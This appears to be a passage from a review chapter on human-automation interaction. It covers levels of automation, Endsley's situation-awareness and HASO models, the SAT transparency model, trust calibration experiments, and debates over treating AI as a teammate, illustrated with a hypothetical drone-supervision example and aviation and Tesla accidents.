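In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, rejected levels of autonomy as a guide to design. Its main complaint was that the levels focus attention on the computer, when military success depends on how the computer and its operator work together. The Board also objected to the implication that a vehicle has one level for a whole mission. It wanted designers to decide explicitly which person or computer would perform each cognitive function, and to let that assignment change between phases of a mission.

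Two versions of the drone software support the complaint. Both list possible routes and leave the choice to the supervisor, so they are at the same level of automation. But only the second shows which wind reading ruled out a route and recalculates when the supervisor corrects that reading. The supervisor and software can therefore catch each other's mistakes only in the second version, and the level of automation doesn't reflect this difference.

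*Some Recent Advances in Human-Automation Interaction Design Methods and Future Research Directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarised similar criticisms from a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Mary Cummings thought levels of automation were useful for classifying systems but not for designing them. Neelam Naikar argued that the levels record who does a task but leave out who else could do it, which matters when conditions change. Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed starting the design from how person and machine depend on each other. Kaber, who helped create the 1999 levels, wanted better descriptions of how people respond to each one. He also noted that the standard levels of driving automation did not address safety.

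Endsley replied in the same issue that the level of automation is still a key part of design. This is true even of the Board's own proposal, because assigning a function to a person or a machine sets its level of automation. The experiments also show that this choice affects performance. The Board's objection is valid against labeling a whole vehicle or mission with one level, but not against using a level to describe one function at one moment, as the stage model and the MD-11 example do.

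Endsley conceded that designers need more than levels of automation, and pointed to her 2017 Human-Autonomy System Oversight (HASO) model. In this model, the design of the automation and its interface affects where supervisors direct their attention and how engaged they are in the task. Attention and engagement then affect their SA, and so whether they can step in. The design choices include the level of automation and adaptive automation, and Endsley adds three properties that the older schemes leave out.

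*Robustness* is the range of conditions that the system can sense, understand and handle properly. Drone software that copes with gusts but not with a lost radio link is less robust than software that copes with both, even if both choose and fly routes at the same level of automation. The supervisor of the less robust software has to watch for more situations.

*Span of control* is the range of functions that the automation covers. One system may only hold a drone's position, while another also manages its battery, camera and route. A wider span relieves the supervisor of more work but gives them more automated behaviour to understand when something goes wrong.

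*Control granularity* is how finely the person has to break down a task when giving commands. Endsley describes four steps, illustrated here with the drones. Under manual control, the supervisor steers. Under programmable control, she enters each point on the route. Under playbook control, she calls up a prepared procedure, such as "inspect this line". Under goal-based control, she asks for photographs of every pylon before dark and leaves the rest to the software.

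HASO is more useful as a list of things to consider than for predicting results. It does not quantify how much a wider span reduces SA, or how much robustness would make up for it. Researchers could test parts of it by holding the level of automation constant and varying only the granularity, then measuring SA and recovery as in the 1999 experiment.

The model also shows a difficulty in Endsley's own recommendations. For crews working with uncrewed vehicles, she recommends highly robust automation with a wide span that accepts goal-level commands. Her automation conundrum implies that supervisors of such a system would be among the least likely to know what it was doing when it failed. She relies on the interface to give them the understanding that manual work would otherwise have provided.

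## What a supervisor needs to know about the machine itself

The task analysis of the drone supervisor's job listed facts about the flight, such as the wind on each route and the charge left on arrival. When software chooses the routes, the supervisor also needs to know about the software. Suppose the wind sensor behind the ridge stopped transmitting 40 minutes ago, and the route planner is still using the last reading, a headwind of 2 metres per second. The headwind has since risen to 7, so on that route drone B would come down about 4 km short of the pad. A colleague has told the supervisor about the stronger wind, but she may assume that the planner has allowed for it and let the drone go.

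According to Endsley, before supervisors trust a system in a particular situation, they should be able to tell whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is within the conditions it was programmed for, and whether its actions will meet their goals. The drone planner is working, and the weather is within its design limits, but its data are bad, so its route will not get the drone home. The supervisor also needs to know the planner's mode, because a route it is about to fly needs checking sooner than one it only suggests. The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming added that supervisors need to know the system's next actions and its confidence in its output.

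In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley divided the SA of people working with AI into three kinds. *Taskwork SA* is knowledge of the job and its surroundings, such as the true wind behind the ridge. *Agent SA* is knowledge of the machine, such as the age of the planner's wind reading. *Teamwork SA* is knowledge of how the person and the machine are sharing the work, such as whether the planner waits for approval or launches in 30 seconds unless someone objects. A person can have one kind without the others. The crew of the China Airlines 747 knew that an engine had lost power but lacked agent SA, because they didn't know how hard the autopilot was working to keep the wings level.

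### Transparency and explainability

Endsley distinguishes two ways of informing people about a machine. Transparency shows in real time what the system is doing and will do. Explainability gives the reasons for what the system did, usually afterwards, and improves the user's mental model. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley recommends transparency as the better support for situation awareness (SA) because SA concerns the present and the near future.

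A fatal crash shows why supervisors need to know a system's limits in advance. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot to hold its lane and speed hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car gave no warning, and neither it nor the driver braked. Sixteen months later, the US National Transportation Safety Board explained in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the car had not reacted because Autopilot was not designed to recognise a vehicle crossing its path.

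That explanation could help other drivers by correcting their mental model of Autopilot. Any explanation after the impact would have been too late for this driver, who needed some sign beforehand that the car was not reacting to the lorry. A display marking every vehicle the car had detected could have given him that sign, because the lorry would have been missing. But he might not have looked at it, so transparency would not necessarily have saved him.

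People also need earlier explanations to understand a display. A driver who notices that a lorry is missing from the screen has to know that the car brakes only for what it has detected. The National Academies committee expected displays to become more important as systems learn and change, because users' mental models will often be out of date. It also reported Miller's opposing view that people in fast military operations are too busy to evaluate an AI system as it works, and should learn about it beforehand in training and planning, or afterwards in a debriefing. Miller's argument is strong when people have only seconds to act, but the drone supervisor has a few minutes, long enough to read that a wind reading is 40 minutes old.

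The distinction is less clear when a system gives its reasons together with a recommendation. Such reasons are explanations in content, but they arrive in time to affect the decision, and the best-known model of transparency includes them.

### The SAT model

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the SA-based agent transparency (SAT) model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It sorts what an agent should show its operator into three levels. The table applies these to the drone planner and matches them to Endsley's levels.

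| SAT level | What the agent shows | Example from the drone planner | SA it should support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state, goals and proposed actions | Drone B will fly home behind the ridge, starting in 30 seconds | Level 1, perception |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The headwind rules out the direct route | Level 2, comprehension |
| 3 | Its projected outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty | Drone B should land with 7% charge, but the wind estimate is uncertain | Level 3, projection |

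The SAT levels match Endsley's only loosely, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged. Endsley's levels describe a person's knowledge, whereas the SAT levels describe information on a display, which the person may not read or may misunderstand. Endsley's levels also build on one another, but an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result from the SAT display, not the reasoning.

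Plans also fit poorly, because they belong to SAT level 1, yet a supervisor who knows what the machine will do next has projected its behaviour, which is Level 3 SA. Uncertainty is also hard to confine to one level. The National Academies committee cites work by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about the future, and about whether a chosen action will succeed. If the planner reported only that drone B's arrival was uncertain, the supervisor would not learn that the cause was a dead sensor, which she might be able to work around with a phone call.

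SAT levels also matched levels of SA only loosely in an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reviews this experiment and other tests of the model. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot through its display, and answered questions like those in SAGAT. When the display added the robot's projections to its reasoning, people predicted its future state better, as the model implies. But they also understood its reasons better, so information from SAT level 3 had improved Level 2 SA. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit, and workload was the same with every display.

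### Calibrated trust

Chen and colleagues expected transparency to improve performance mainly by calibrating trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability, so that people rely on the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Proper use | Disuse, from too little trust |
| Machine is wrong | Misuse, from too much trust | Proper disuse |

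They also allowed for an operator who correctly overrules the machine and then makes a different mistake. The drone supervisor might reject the route behind the ridge and choose the direct one, which ends in the reservoir.

On this account, transparency should reduce trust when it reveals that a machine is unreliable. An experimenter who finds that people trust a more transparent system more therefore still has to show that the extra trust is deserved. This requires counting correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, since someone who accepts everything will score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

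These counts come from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016). College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through missions, and for each mission an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added projections and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

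| Information added to the display | Change in correct acceptance | Change in correct rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +11% | +12% |
| Projections and uncertainty | +2% | +14% |

Showing the machine's reasoning helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice, while showing its projections and uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting bad advice. If the figures are percentage points, the most detailed display produced about 1.4 more correct decisions in every eight missions than the basic one (0.13 × 5 + 0.26 × 3). Workload was no higher by the students' own ratings or by the objective measures, and the students responded as quickly as before.

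Trust also rose with transparency, although the agent was wrong equally often with all three displays. By Chen and colleagues' standard, that rise alone would not be a success and might even be a warning. The improvement in rejections is reassuring because it shows that the students had not simply become more willing to agree. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that people may come to trust an agent that displays its uncertainty because they can then rely on it to indicate when it could be wrong.

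The experiment favoured transparency in several ways. The agent erred because it lacked facts that the students had, so displaying its reasoning let them see what it had left out. The displayed reasoning also accurately described the simulated agent's plans, which a designer can't take for granted in a real system. The agent was wrong three times in eight, which gave the students a strong reason to keep checking it. The automation conundrum suggests that they would read the same display less carefully if the agent were wrong once in a thousand missions. Three of the researchers, Chen, Michael Barnes and Katelyn Procci, had helped create the SAT model.

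Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface and tested uncertainty separately from the other projections. Performance was again best with the most information, and workload again did not rise. But people took significantly longer to respond, apparently because they had more to read. A few more seconds would matter little to the drone supervisor, who has three minutes to choose a route, but they could cancel the benefit in a task with less time.

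### When more information did not help

Other studies also generally support transparency. The National Academies committee cites a 2022 review by Wickens and colleagues of 15 studies, which found that transparency reduced the harm from being out of the loop. But the committee noted that researchers had displayed very different kinds of information as "transparency". A designer can't work out from an average across such studies what to put on a particular screen, and some added information has made people perform worse.

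Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe two experiments in which Julia Wright and colleagues tested the effect of giving reasons. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. One version of the agent gave no reason, a second gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also gave the age of the information, such as one hour.

In the first experiment, participants had no information about the alternative route. When the agent gave a reason for its suggestions, they were less likely to accept them uncritically and made better choices, without reporting a higher workload. These gains disappeared when the agent also gave the age of the report. Both the group given this extra detail and the group given no reason reported more trust than the group given only the reason.

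This result seems to conflict with the drone example, where the supervisor needed to know the age of a reading. The difference may be in what people could do with that information. A participant told that a fog report was an hour old still had to judge whether the fog had cleared. The drone planner could avoid this problem by showing what the age implies along with the age itself: the ridge sensor has failed, and drone B will not get home if the headwind there exceeds 3.7 metres per second. The supervisor would then have a threshold to check with her colleague.

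In the second experiment, participants could see information about both routes. This time the machine's reasons gave no clear benefit, and they seemed to hurt the performance of people who described themselves as prone to complacency. Someone who already has the facts may gain little from a machine's reasons, and may stop checking when a reason sounds plausible.

Explanations can also raise trust without justifying it. The National Academies committee cites experiments in which people trusted a system more after receiving explanations that contained no meaningful new information. Helldin and colleagues (2014) found that showing a classifier's uncertainty improved trust and accuracy but slowed people down and increased their workload. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of an unmanned-vehicle interface based on the SAT model, found that showing uncertainty improved performance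 but seemed to reduce usability. Designers who choose between displays by asking users which they prefer might therefore reject the one that improves performance.

Recent work puts more emphasis on what supervisors need besides a transparent display. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 articles on automated systems and concluded that supervisors need the power to intervene as well as an understanding of the system. They cite an estimate that drivers need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control, ten times the average takeover time in Zhang's meta-analysis. The two figures measure different things, but together they suggest that drivers may take control long before a display has restored their SA. The review did not combine effect sizes, and its literature search dates from November 2022, so it cannot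 show how well transparency works in newer AI systems.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, designed a decision aid for air traffic controllers made up of several language-model agents. A supervising agent checks the others for old data, contradictions and situations outside their tested range, and flags possible problems on the controller's display. The system also estimates the controller's workload and adjusts how many alerts it shows. Hildebrandt warned that agents built on the same underlying model would probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. He did not test the design with controllers.

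His design addresses a weakness of every display described so far. A machine can report only the problems it detects. If the drone planner does not record when its wind readings arrived, it will show an old reading as current and predict a safe landing with full confidence. A supervisor who sees a detailed, confident display may then be less likely to check than one who sees only a proposed route.

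### One driver and a Tesla

In a 2017 study, Endsley recorded her own experiences with the automation in a Tesla Model S over six months. She reported problems with driver training, difficulty building a mental model of the car, mode confusion, and unexpected interactions between modes. She also found herself susceptible to distraction.

Some of her observations went beyond the older research on automation. Her SA became more variable, which makes sense because a driver who isn't steering can either study the traffic or look at something else. She gave the car separate commands, such as setting a speed and switching the steering on or off, instead of controlling it continuously. Her decisions also became more complex. At a difficult junction, for example, a driver has to judge both what the traffic is doing and whether the car can cope.

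Endsley used such problems to evaluate the car against a set of design principles. The table shows what these principles require of a car that can control its own speed and steering. The examples are illustrations, not findings from her study.

| Principle | What the driver should be able to tell |
|---|---|
| Make modes and limits stand out | Whether the car is controlling speed, steering or both, and whether it is losing sight of the lane markings |
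| Support changes of mode | That the car is handing back control, and which part of it |
| Make behaviour understandable | Whether it is slowing for a vehicle ahead or for a speed limit |
| Make behaviour predictable | That it is about to change lanes |

A simple interface can mislead drivers when the mode changes. In a Model S of that period, a driver who turned the wheel to take over switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. The driver could reasonably believe that they were in full manual control, and then be surprised when the car accelerated. Showing both modes prominently would help, as would a distinct signal that only the steering had switched off. An explanation in the manual would help only drivers who remembered it at that moment.

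A study of one driver can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. Endsley was also an unusual driver, having spent three decades studying these failures. She may have noticed lapses that others would miss, or found problems because she expected them. She also had to assess her own SA, and her later meta-analysis found that self-ratings diverge from objective tests. Tesla changes its cars through software updates, so her observations may not apply to later versions.

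Larger studies support some of her concerns. In *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Mental Models of Autopilot?*, drivers interviewed after a week mostly understood what the system could do, but some misunderstood its purpose and limits, especially in cities. FenderBender's *Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) reports a study in which drivers did not always understand important information on the displays of automated cars.

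Evidence on attention is more encouraging. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, an MIT study, examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements among drivers who used the system for about 35% of their miles. It identified 8,729 tricky situations and concluded that these drivers had remained vigilant enough to respond in time. But if a driver overlooked a hazard and passed it safely with Autopilot still on, there would have been no disengagement to examine.

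## Treating the machine as a teammate

In supervisory control, a person instructs a machine and watches it. Researchers on human-autonomy teaming (HAT) want some machines to be more like colleagues. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a military pilot. Setting a heading on the autopilot is much like choosing a floor in a lift, and the pilot can easily check the result. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a trusted wingman, although the pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases. A wingman has to respond to threats that nobody specified beforehand, so the pilot has to wonder whether the drone will help when needed and whether it is responding to the same threats.

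As Thomas O'Neill explains in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, the field had no common criteria for what counts as a human-autonomy team. He, Nathan McNeese and colleagues therefore chose their own when they reviewed the experiments, and McNeese lists them in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. At least two members must work interdependently towards a common goal, and at least one must be an autonomous agent with its own role and considerable agency. Most writers also expect communication in both directions.

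By these criteria, software that flies a route the supervisor has drawn is a tool. Suppose the software instead divides the pylons among the three drones, requests wind information from the supervisor when a sensor fails, and warns her that rerouting drone B will delay drone C. It then has its own role, and it and the supervisor each need information from the other to do their parts well.

The boundary between automation and autonomy is still vague. Lyons and colleagues concede that machines are deterministic, so the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder". *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 review, makes social bonding part of teaming. That seems too demanding for the study of oversight, since a supervisor doesn't need to feel attached to route-planning software to catch its mistakes.

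### Knowing your own part and agreeing on the rest

Endsley defined team SA as the degree to which every member of a team has the SA that their own responsibilities require. The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming points out that information doesn't help a team if the member who needs it doesn't have it. Shared SA is the degree to which members have the same SA about the things their roles have in common. For example, the technician who changes the batteries can ignore the wind behind the ridge, but she and the supervisor must agree on which drone will land next.

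Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) note in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that research on human-machine teams uses the two terms interchangeably. This loses a useful distinction, because a team can fail even when each member understands their own part well.

Suppose the supervisor orders drone B home at 60 metres. She means 60 metres above the ground, and has checked that nothing on the route is taller than 40 metres. The software measures height from the landing pad, so it keeps the drone 60 metres above the pad. The route crosses a spur of the valley that rises 70 metres above the pad, and drone B hits the hillside 10 metres below the top. The supervisor knew about the obstacles and the software measured the drone's height correctly, but the display didn't show that they were using different starting points for the 60 metres.

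Strictly speaking, the supervisor's role also required her to know how the software measured height, so her individual SA had a gap, but a tester who asked her only about trees and masts would have missed it. Testing whether team members agree isn't enough either, because they can agree on something false. If two members answer 20 questions about facts they both need, and are both right on 14, give the same wrong answer on 2 and differ on 4, they agree on 80% of the questions but are both right on only 70%.

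Team members can also have different goals. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) gives the example of a pilot who wants to go around (break off a landing and climb away) while the automation is landing the aircraft. Nearly the reverse happened at Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, when the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 accidentally triggered the automatic go-around. The crew kept trying to land, pushing the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The captain had told the first officer that he had triggered the go-around, so the crew knew something about the conflict but failed to resolve it.

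The National Academies committee cites five studies of human teams in which team situation awareness (SA) predicted team performance and four in which shared SA did, with one study on both lists. The committee thought the models from this research could also guide work on teams that include AI, but it left open how much shared SA such teams need.

### Ten challenges

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) drew on how people coordinate to argue that joint work depends first on a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and repair misunderstandings. Anyone about to drop out of the agreement has to signal it. Drivers rushing someone to hospital do this by turning on their emergency blinkers, which warns others not to expect normal driving.

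People who work together must also predict and direct one another, and maintain common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Showing everyone the same information does not guarantee common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander called one of his staff to make sure that he had seen it, because the commander could not tell from the display.

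The table lists the ten challenges with invented examples from the drone software. The last column shows how *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) later related them to three requirements.

| Challenge | What the drone software might do | Related requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enter a Basic Compact | Report that it can no longer plan reliable routes | Predictability |
| 2. Model the other members | Register that the supervisor is busy with drone C | Predictability |
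| 3. Be mutually predictable | Choose similar routes in similar weather | Predictability |
| 4. Be directable | Apply a new no-fly area at once | Directability |
| 5. Reveal status and intentions | Show the next route before flying it | Observability |
| 6. Interpret signals | Treat a long pause before approval as possible doubt | Observability |
| 7. Negotiate goals | Offer to skip two pylons so that the drone gets home | Directability |
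| 8. Plan collaboratively | Let the supervisor change one part of a plan and keep the rest | All three |
| 9. Help manage attention | Point out a falling battery but not every gust | Observability |
| 10. Control the cost of coordination | Stop asking for confirmation at every pylon | Not directly covered |

Some of these challenges conflict. Klein and colleagues pointed out that software that adapts to its user's habits may model the user better but become harder to predict. The ninth challenge is also harder to meet than it looks. An autopilot can hide a growing problem by compensating for it, as the China Airlines 747's did. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound too early in some conditions and too late in others.

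Klein and colleagues did not claim that designers could meet all ten challenges. They thought no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter the kind of compact people make. At best, they thought, a future agent might be a teammate like a young child or a novice, who takes language too literally and anticipates poorly. Language models have since made the problem of literalness much less severe. How well an agent anticipates depends on the agent and the task, so researchers have to test it case by case.

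### From a list to a design

A list of a good teammate's qualities is hard to turn into software, so Johnson and colleagues proposed coactive design. Two of them, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, had also helped write the ten challenges. Coactive design starts from interdependence, which can be hard or soft. In a *hard* dependency, one party can't do the job without the other. In a *soft* one, help is optional but would make the work faster or more reliable, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspected that great teams differ from good ones in how they handle soft dependencies.

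Designers then build three properties into the system that apply to both the human and the machine. *Observability* means that each can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge of the task. *Predictability* means that each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. *Directability* means that each can influence what the other does, by a command or something as mild as a warning.

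To use the method, a designer breaks the job into subtasks, lists the capacities each one requires, and rates who could perform it and who could help. Suppose drone B has to land away from the pad. Its software can find open ground in the camera image, but occasionally mistakes a pond for a meadow. The supervisor can recognise a pond at a glance. This is a soft dependency, because the drone can land without her. To make use of her help, the designer has the drone send her the image with the chosen spot marked (observability) and hover for ten seconds before it descends (predictability). The designer also gives her a button that sends the drone to a different spot, without which she could not stop it from landing in the pond (directability).

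Each remedy can bring new dependencies. In Johnson and colleagues' example, a guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight but needs the owner to direct it. Similarly, when the drone hovers, it uses battery, so the route planner has to leave enough charge for it. They also warned that too much information can be as harmful as too little, so designers should provide just enough of each property to support the dependencies they have chosen. Johnson and colleagues applied the method in a DARPA robotics competition.

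### Models from NASA, the Air Force and the National Academies

*Human Automation Teaming* describes three elements of NASA's model of teaming: transparency, two-way communication and human-directed execution. The automation shows the reasoning behind its recommendations, the operator can communicate directly with it, and the operator takes the final action. The researchers built these features into an electronic flight bag, the portable computer that holds a pilot's charts and documents. Twelve airline pilots used it in a simulator to choose where to divert when something went wrong. They reported that it made the choice easier and reduced their workload. They also said its information was similar to what a ground dispatcher would send, which made coordinating with dispatchers simpler. These self-reports are better evidence that the pilots liked the system than that they knew more or chose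 better airports.

NASA's third element keeps the pilot in the loop, while the Air Force report allows more variation. Endsley, who wrote the report as the service's chief scientist, proposed "flexible autonomy", in which control of a task, or even a whole aircraft, passes back and forth between airman and machine. The airman normally decides when control passes, except in emergencies when a person can't respond in time. For example, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system takes control at the last possible moment, pulls the aircraft away from the ground, and returns control to the pilot with the wings level.

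As with adaptive automation, someone has to keep track of who is doing what, so the report makes shared SA the foundation of flexible autonomy. The airman and the machine need to agree on their goals, who is performing which function, what each has decided, and how each one's actions affect the other's. Because they may interpret the same data differently, each must communicate its interpretation (Level 2 SA) and its projections (Level 3 SA) as well as the raw data. In the drone company, the software would have to report that it expects drone B to cross the spur at 60 metres above the landing pad. A supervisor who knew that the spur rises 70 metres above the pad would see that the drone was going to hit it.

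The National Academies committee, which Endsley chaired, developed the same idea in 2022. It proposed that people and AI systems each maintain three models of the current situation:

- A model of the *task*, including goals, plans, progress and who is doing what. In older systems this division of work was mostly fixed, so an operator could learn it once. When roles shift during the work, it becomes part of SA and needs constant updating.
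- A model of the *teammate*. People need to know how reliable the AI is in this situation, and the AI may need an estimate of whether its human partner is overloaded.
- A model of the *self*. A tired operator should realise it and hand over work, and an AI system should track its own limits well enough to call for help. The committee stressed that it meant only the tracking of performance, not consciousness.

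The committee presented much of this as a research programme. It asked, for example, whether an AI system's awareness of its operator's state improves performance, and how the operator would understand the resulting changes in its behaviour. The drone software might stop showing minor alerts because it estimates that the supervisor is overloaded. If she doesn't know this, she may assume that all is well.

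### Experiments with artificial teammates

*Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature* (O'Neill et al., 2022) covers 76 experiments that met its criteria for human-autonomy teams. Researchers had mainly varied the agent's characteristics, the make-up of the team, the task, training, communication and differences between the people. Some findings were consistent, but the review called for more work on how these factors lead to better or worse results. Without that knowledge, a designer who sees that one agent helped a team can't tell which of its features to copy.

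The best-known experiments replace one member of a human team with software. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), McNeese and colleagues studied three-member crews that flew a simulated unmanned aircraft to photograph targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the aircraft and a photographer took the pictures, and they coordinated by text message. The navigator and photographer were always people. The pilot varied:

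| Type of team | Pilot | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | A computer agent | 10 |
| Control | An inexperienced person | 10 |
| Experimenter | An experienced member of the research staff | 10 |

Over a whole mission, the synthetic teams performed as well as the control teams, but they processed individual targets less efficiently. The teams with an experienced pilot did better than both. The control teams were novices, so matching them is a weak test. With ten teams in each group, the experiment also had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, so the synthetic teams could have been noticeably worse without the results showing it.

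Communication may partly explain the lower efficiency. Lyons and colleagues report that teams with the synthetic pilot "pushed" less information, meaning that members sent each other less without being asked. Human teams generally perform better when members volunteer information, because nobody has to stop work and ask for it. For example, if the navigator sends the speed limit for the next target before the pilot needs it, the pilot doesn't have to request it and wait.

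Unexpected events exposed the weakness more clearly. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* reviews research in which people working with an artificial agent by text communicated more rigidly than all-human teams, which led them to perform worse when they met an unexpected barrier. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, reports that human-autonomy teams scored significantly lower on a measure of how well members jointly notice and respond to such events. It attributes the gap to synthetic agents that anticipated and coordinated poorly. This is a serious limitation for oversight, which matters most when something unexpected happens.

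These agents had limited language, so it is unclear how far the results apply to language models. Two large experiments from 2025 used models of the GPT-4 generation. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble real product-development problems. Individuals with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two-person teams without it. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral assigned 2,310 people to create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an agent wrote better text, while human pairs made better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, those from both kinds of team performed similarly.

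Both experiments show that a language model can do a substantial part of what a colleague contributes to creative work. But no participant had to notice that a machine was failing and take control within minutes, and newer models have since surpassed the ones used. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of human-AI teaming, found that giving AI more autonomy can help or hurt, depending on how people and AI share control, how smoothly responsibility shifts between them, and whether people can maintain awareness.

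### Can a whole system be aware?

In the theory of *distributed SA* that Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues published in 2006, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and artefacts rather than existing only in people's minds. Each part holds some of the knowledge the task requires, and "transactions" pass it to other parts when they need it. Members need compatible pictures, not identical ones, and one part can make up for a gap in another. On this view, an airliner's crew and its instruments together keep track of the aircraft's speed, even when neither pilot has the figure in mind.

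The theory gives investigators a reason to look beyond the last person who touched the controls. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the sea. Salmon, Guy Walker and Stanton argued in 2016 that the system had lost awareness, and that it was a mistake to blame the pilots for losing it. This view addresses Dekker's worry about prosecutors better than a theory that attributes every loss of awareness to an individual.

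Endsley replied in 2015 that displays and documents contain information but are not aware of anything. A correct wind reading on a screen is useless unless someone reads it. She also denied that her account requires everyone to know the same things, since team SA requires only that each member know what they need for their role.

The two sides would often recommend the same repair. In the drone example, the planner used an old wind reading while the supervisor's colleague knew the true wind. Stanton and Salmon would say that the system held the right information but no transaction carried it to the planner, while Endsley would say that the supervisor lacked SA about the planner's data. Either diagnosis leads a designer to add a way to enter the colleague's report.

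Endsley's account and distributed SA differ more when the machine handles a problem alone. Suppose the planner receives the new wind reading and reroutes drone B without anyone noticing. The system as a whole has responded correctly, and the supervisor's ignorance has done no harm so far. It becomes a problem if she later has to take over and thinks the drone is still on its old route. Endsley's account is therefore better when a person must be ready to intervene. It is also easier to test, because researchers can ask a person questions and score the answers. Distributed SA is more useful for finding where information stopped being passed on in a large organisation.

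Humr and colleagues question whether people and intelligent machines can share SA at all. They argue that such machines can't respond in as many ways as a complex environment demands, can't reason about what would have happened otherwise, and have no equivalent of the pain or pleasure that alerts people to something important. Their argument is conceptual and applies best to sharing in which both parties grasp what a situation means. A supervisor and a route planner can avoid the hillside with much less shared understanding, as long as both measure height from the same reference point.

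### The objection to "teammate"

In their 2007 paper *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass asked whether robots could meet the requirements of successful human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so they can't put a team's interests above their own as a human member can. Groom and Nass expected people to find robots untrustworthy and reject them from teams, and preferred to design robots that complement people's abilities.

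Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, worried about the opposite error. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he wrote that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and named Johnson and colleagues as people who suggest otherwise. He wanted designers to make human responsibility clear. He also rejected the assumption that more automation must mean less human control, which he traced to Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated yet gives the surgeon finer control than a hand-held instrument. He thought users of a well-designed machine see themselves as operating it.

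Advocates of teaming can reply that teammates need not be equals. *Autonomous Horizons* leaves authority and responsibility for warfare with airmen, and NASA's model leaves execution to the pilot. The two sides also give some of the same practical advice. Shneiderman criticises Boeing for leaving the 737 MAX's nose-down software out of the pilots' manual, and that omission also fails to meet Klein and colleagues' fifth challenge, to reveal status and intentions. The two sides disagree more sharply about the seventh challenge, goal negotiation, because it gives the machine some say in what the work is for.

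The reply does not fully settle who is responsible when mixed teams fail. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, a 2024 study, calls for policies on "shared accountability" to apportion blame in such cases. Blaming software achieves little, since software can't compensate anyone or be deterred, and the blame may draw attention away from the people who built or deployed it. According to its title, the study also found that an agent's rank affected trust, though apparent rank is a poor reason to trust an agent.

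People may take the word "teammate" less literally than its critics fear. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that they tend to see AI as a subordinate and find working with it less meaningful than working with another person. But a 1996 experiment that Nass helped run gives Shneiderman's worry some support. In *Can Computers Be Teammates?*, 56 people worked on a problem with a computer. Those who were told that they and the computer depended on each other rated its information as better and conformed to it more. Sharing only a team identity had no such effect. A company that calls its route planner a tool but judges the supervisor and planner by a joint score might therefore still encourage her to defer to it.

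## What DARPA's programmes on human-machine teaming tested

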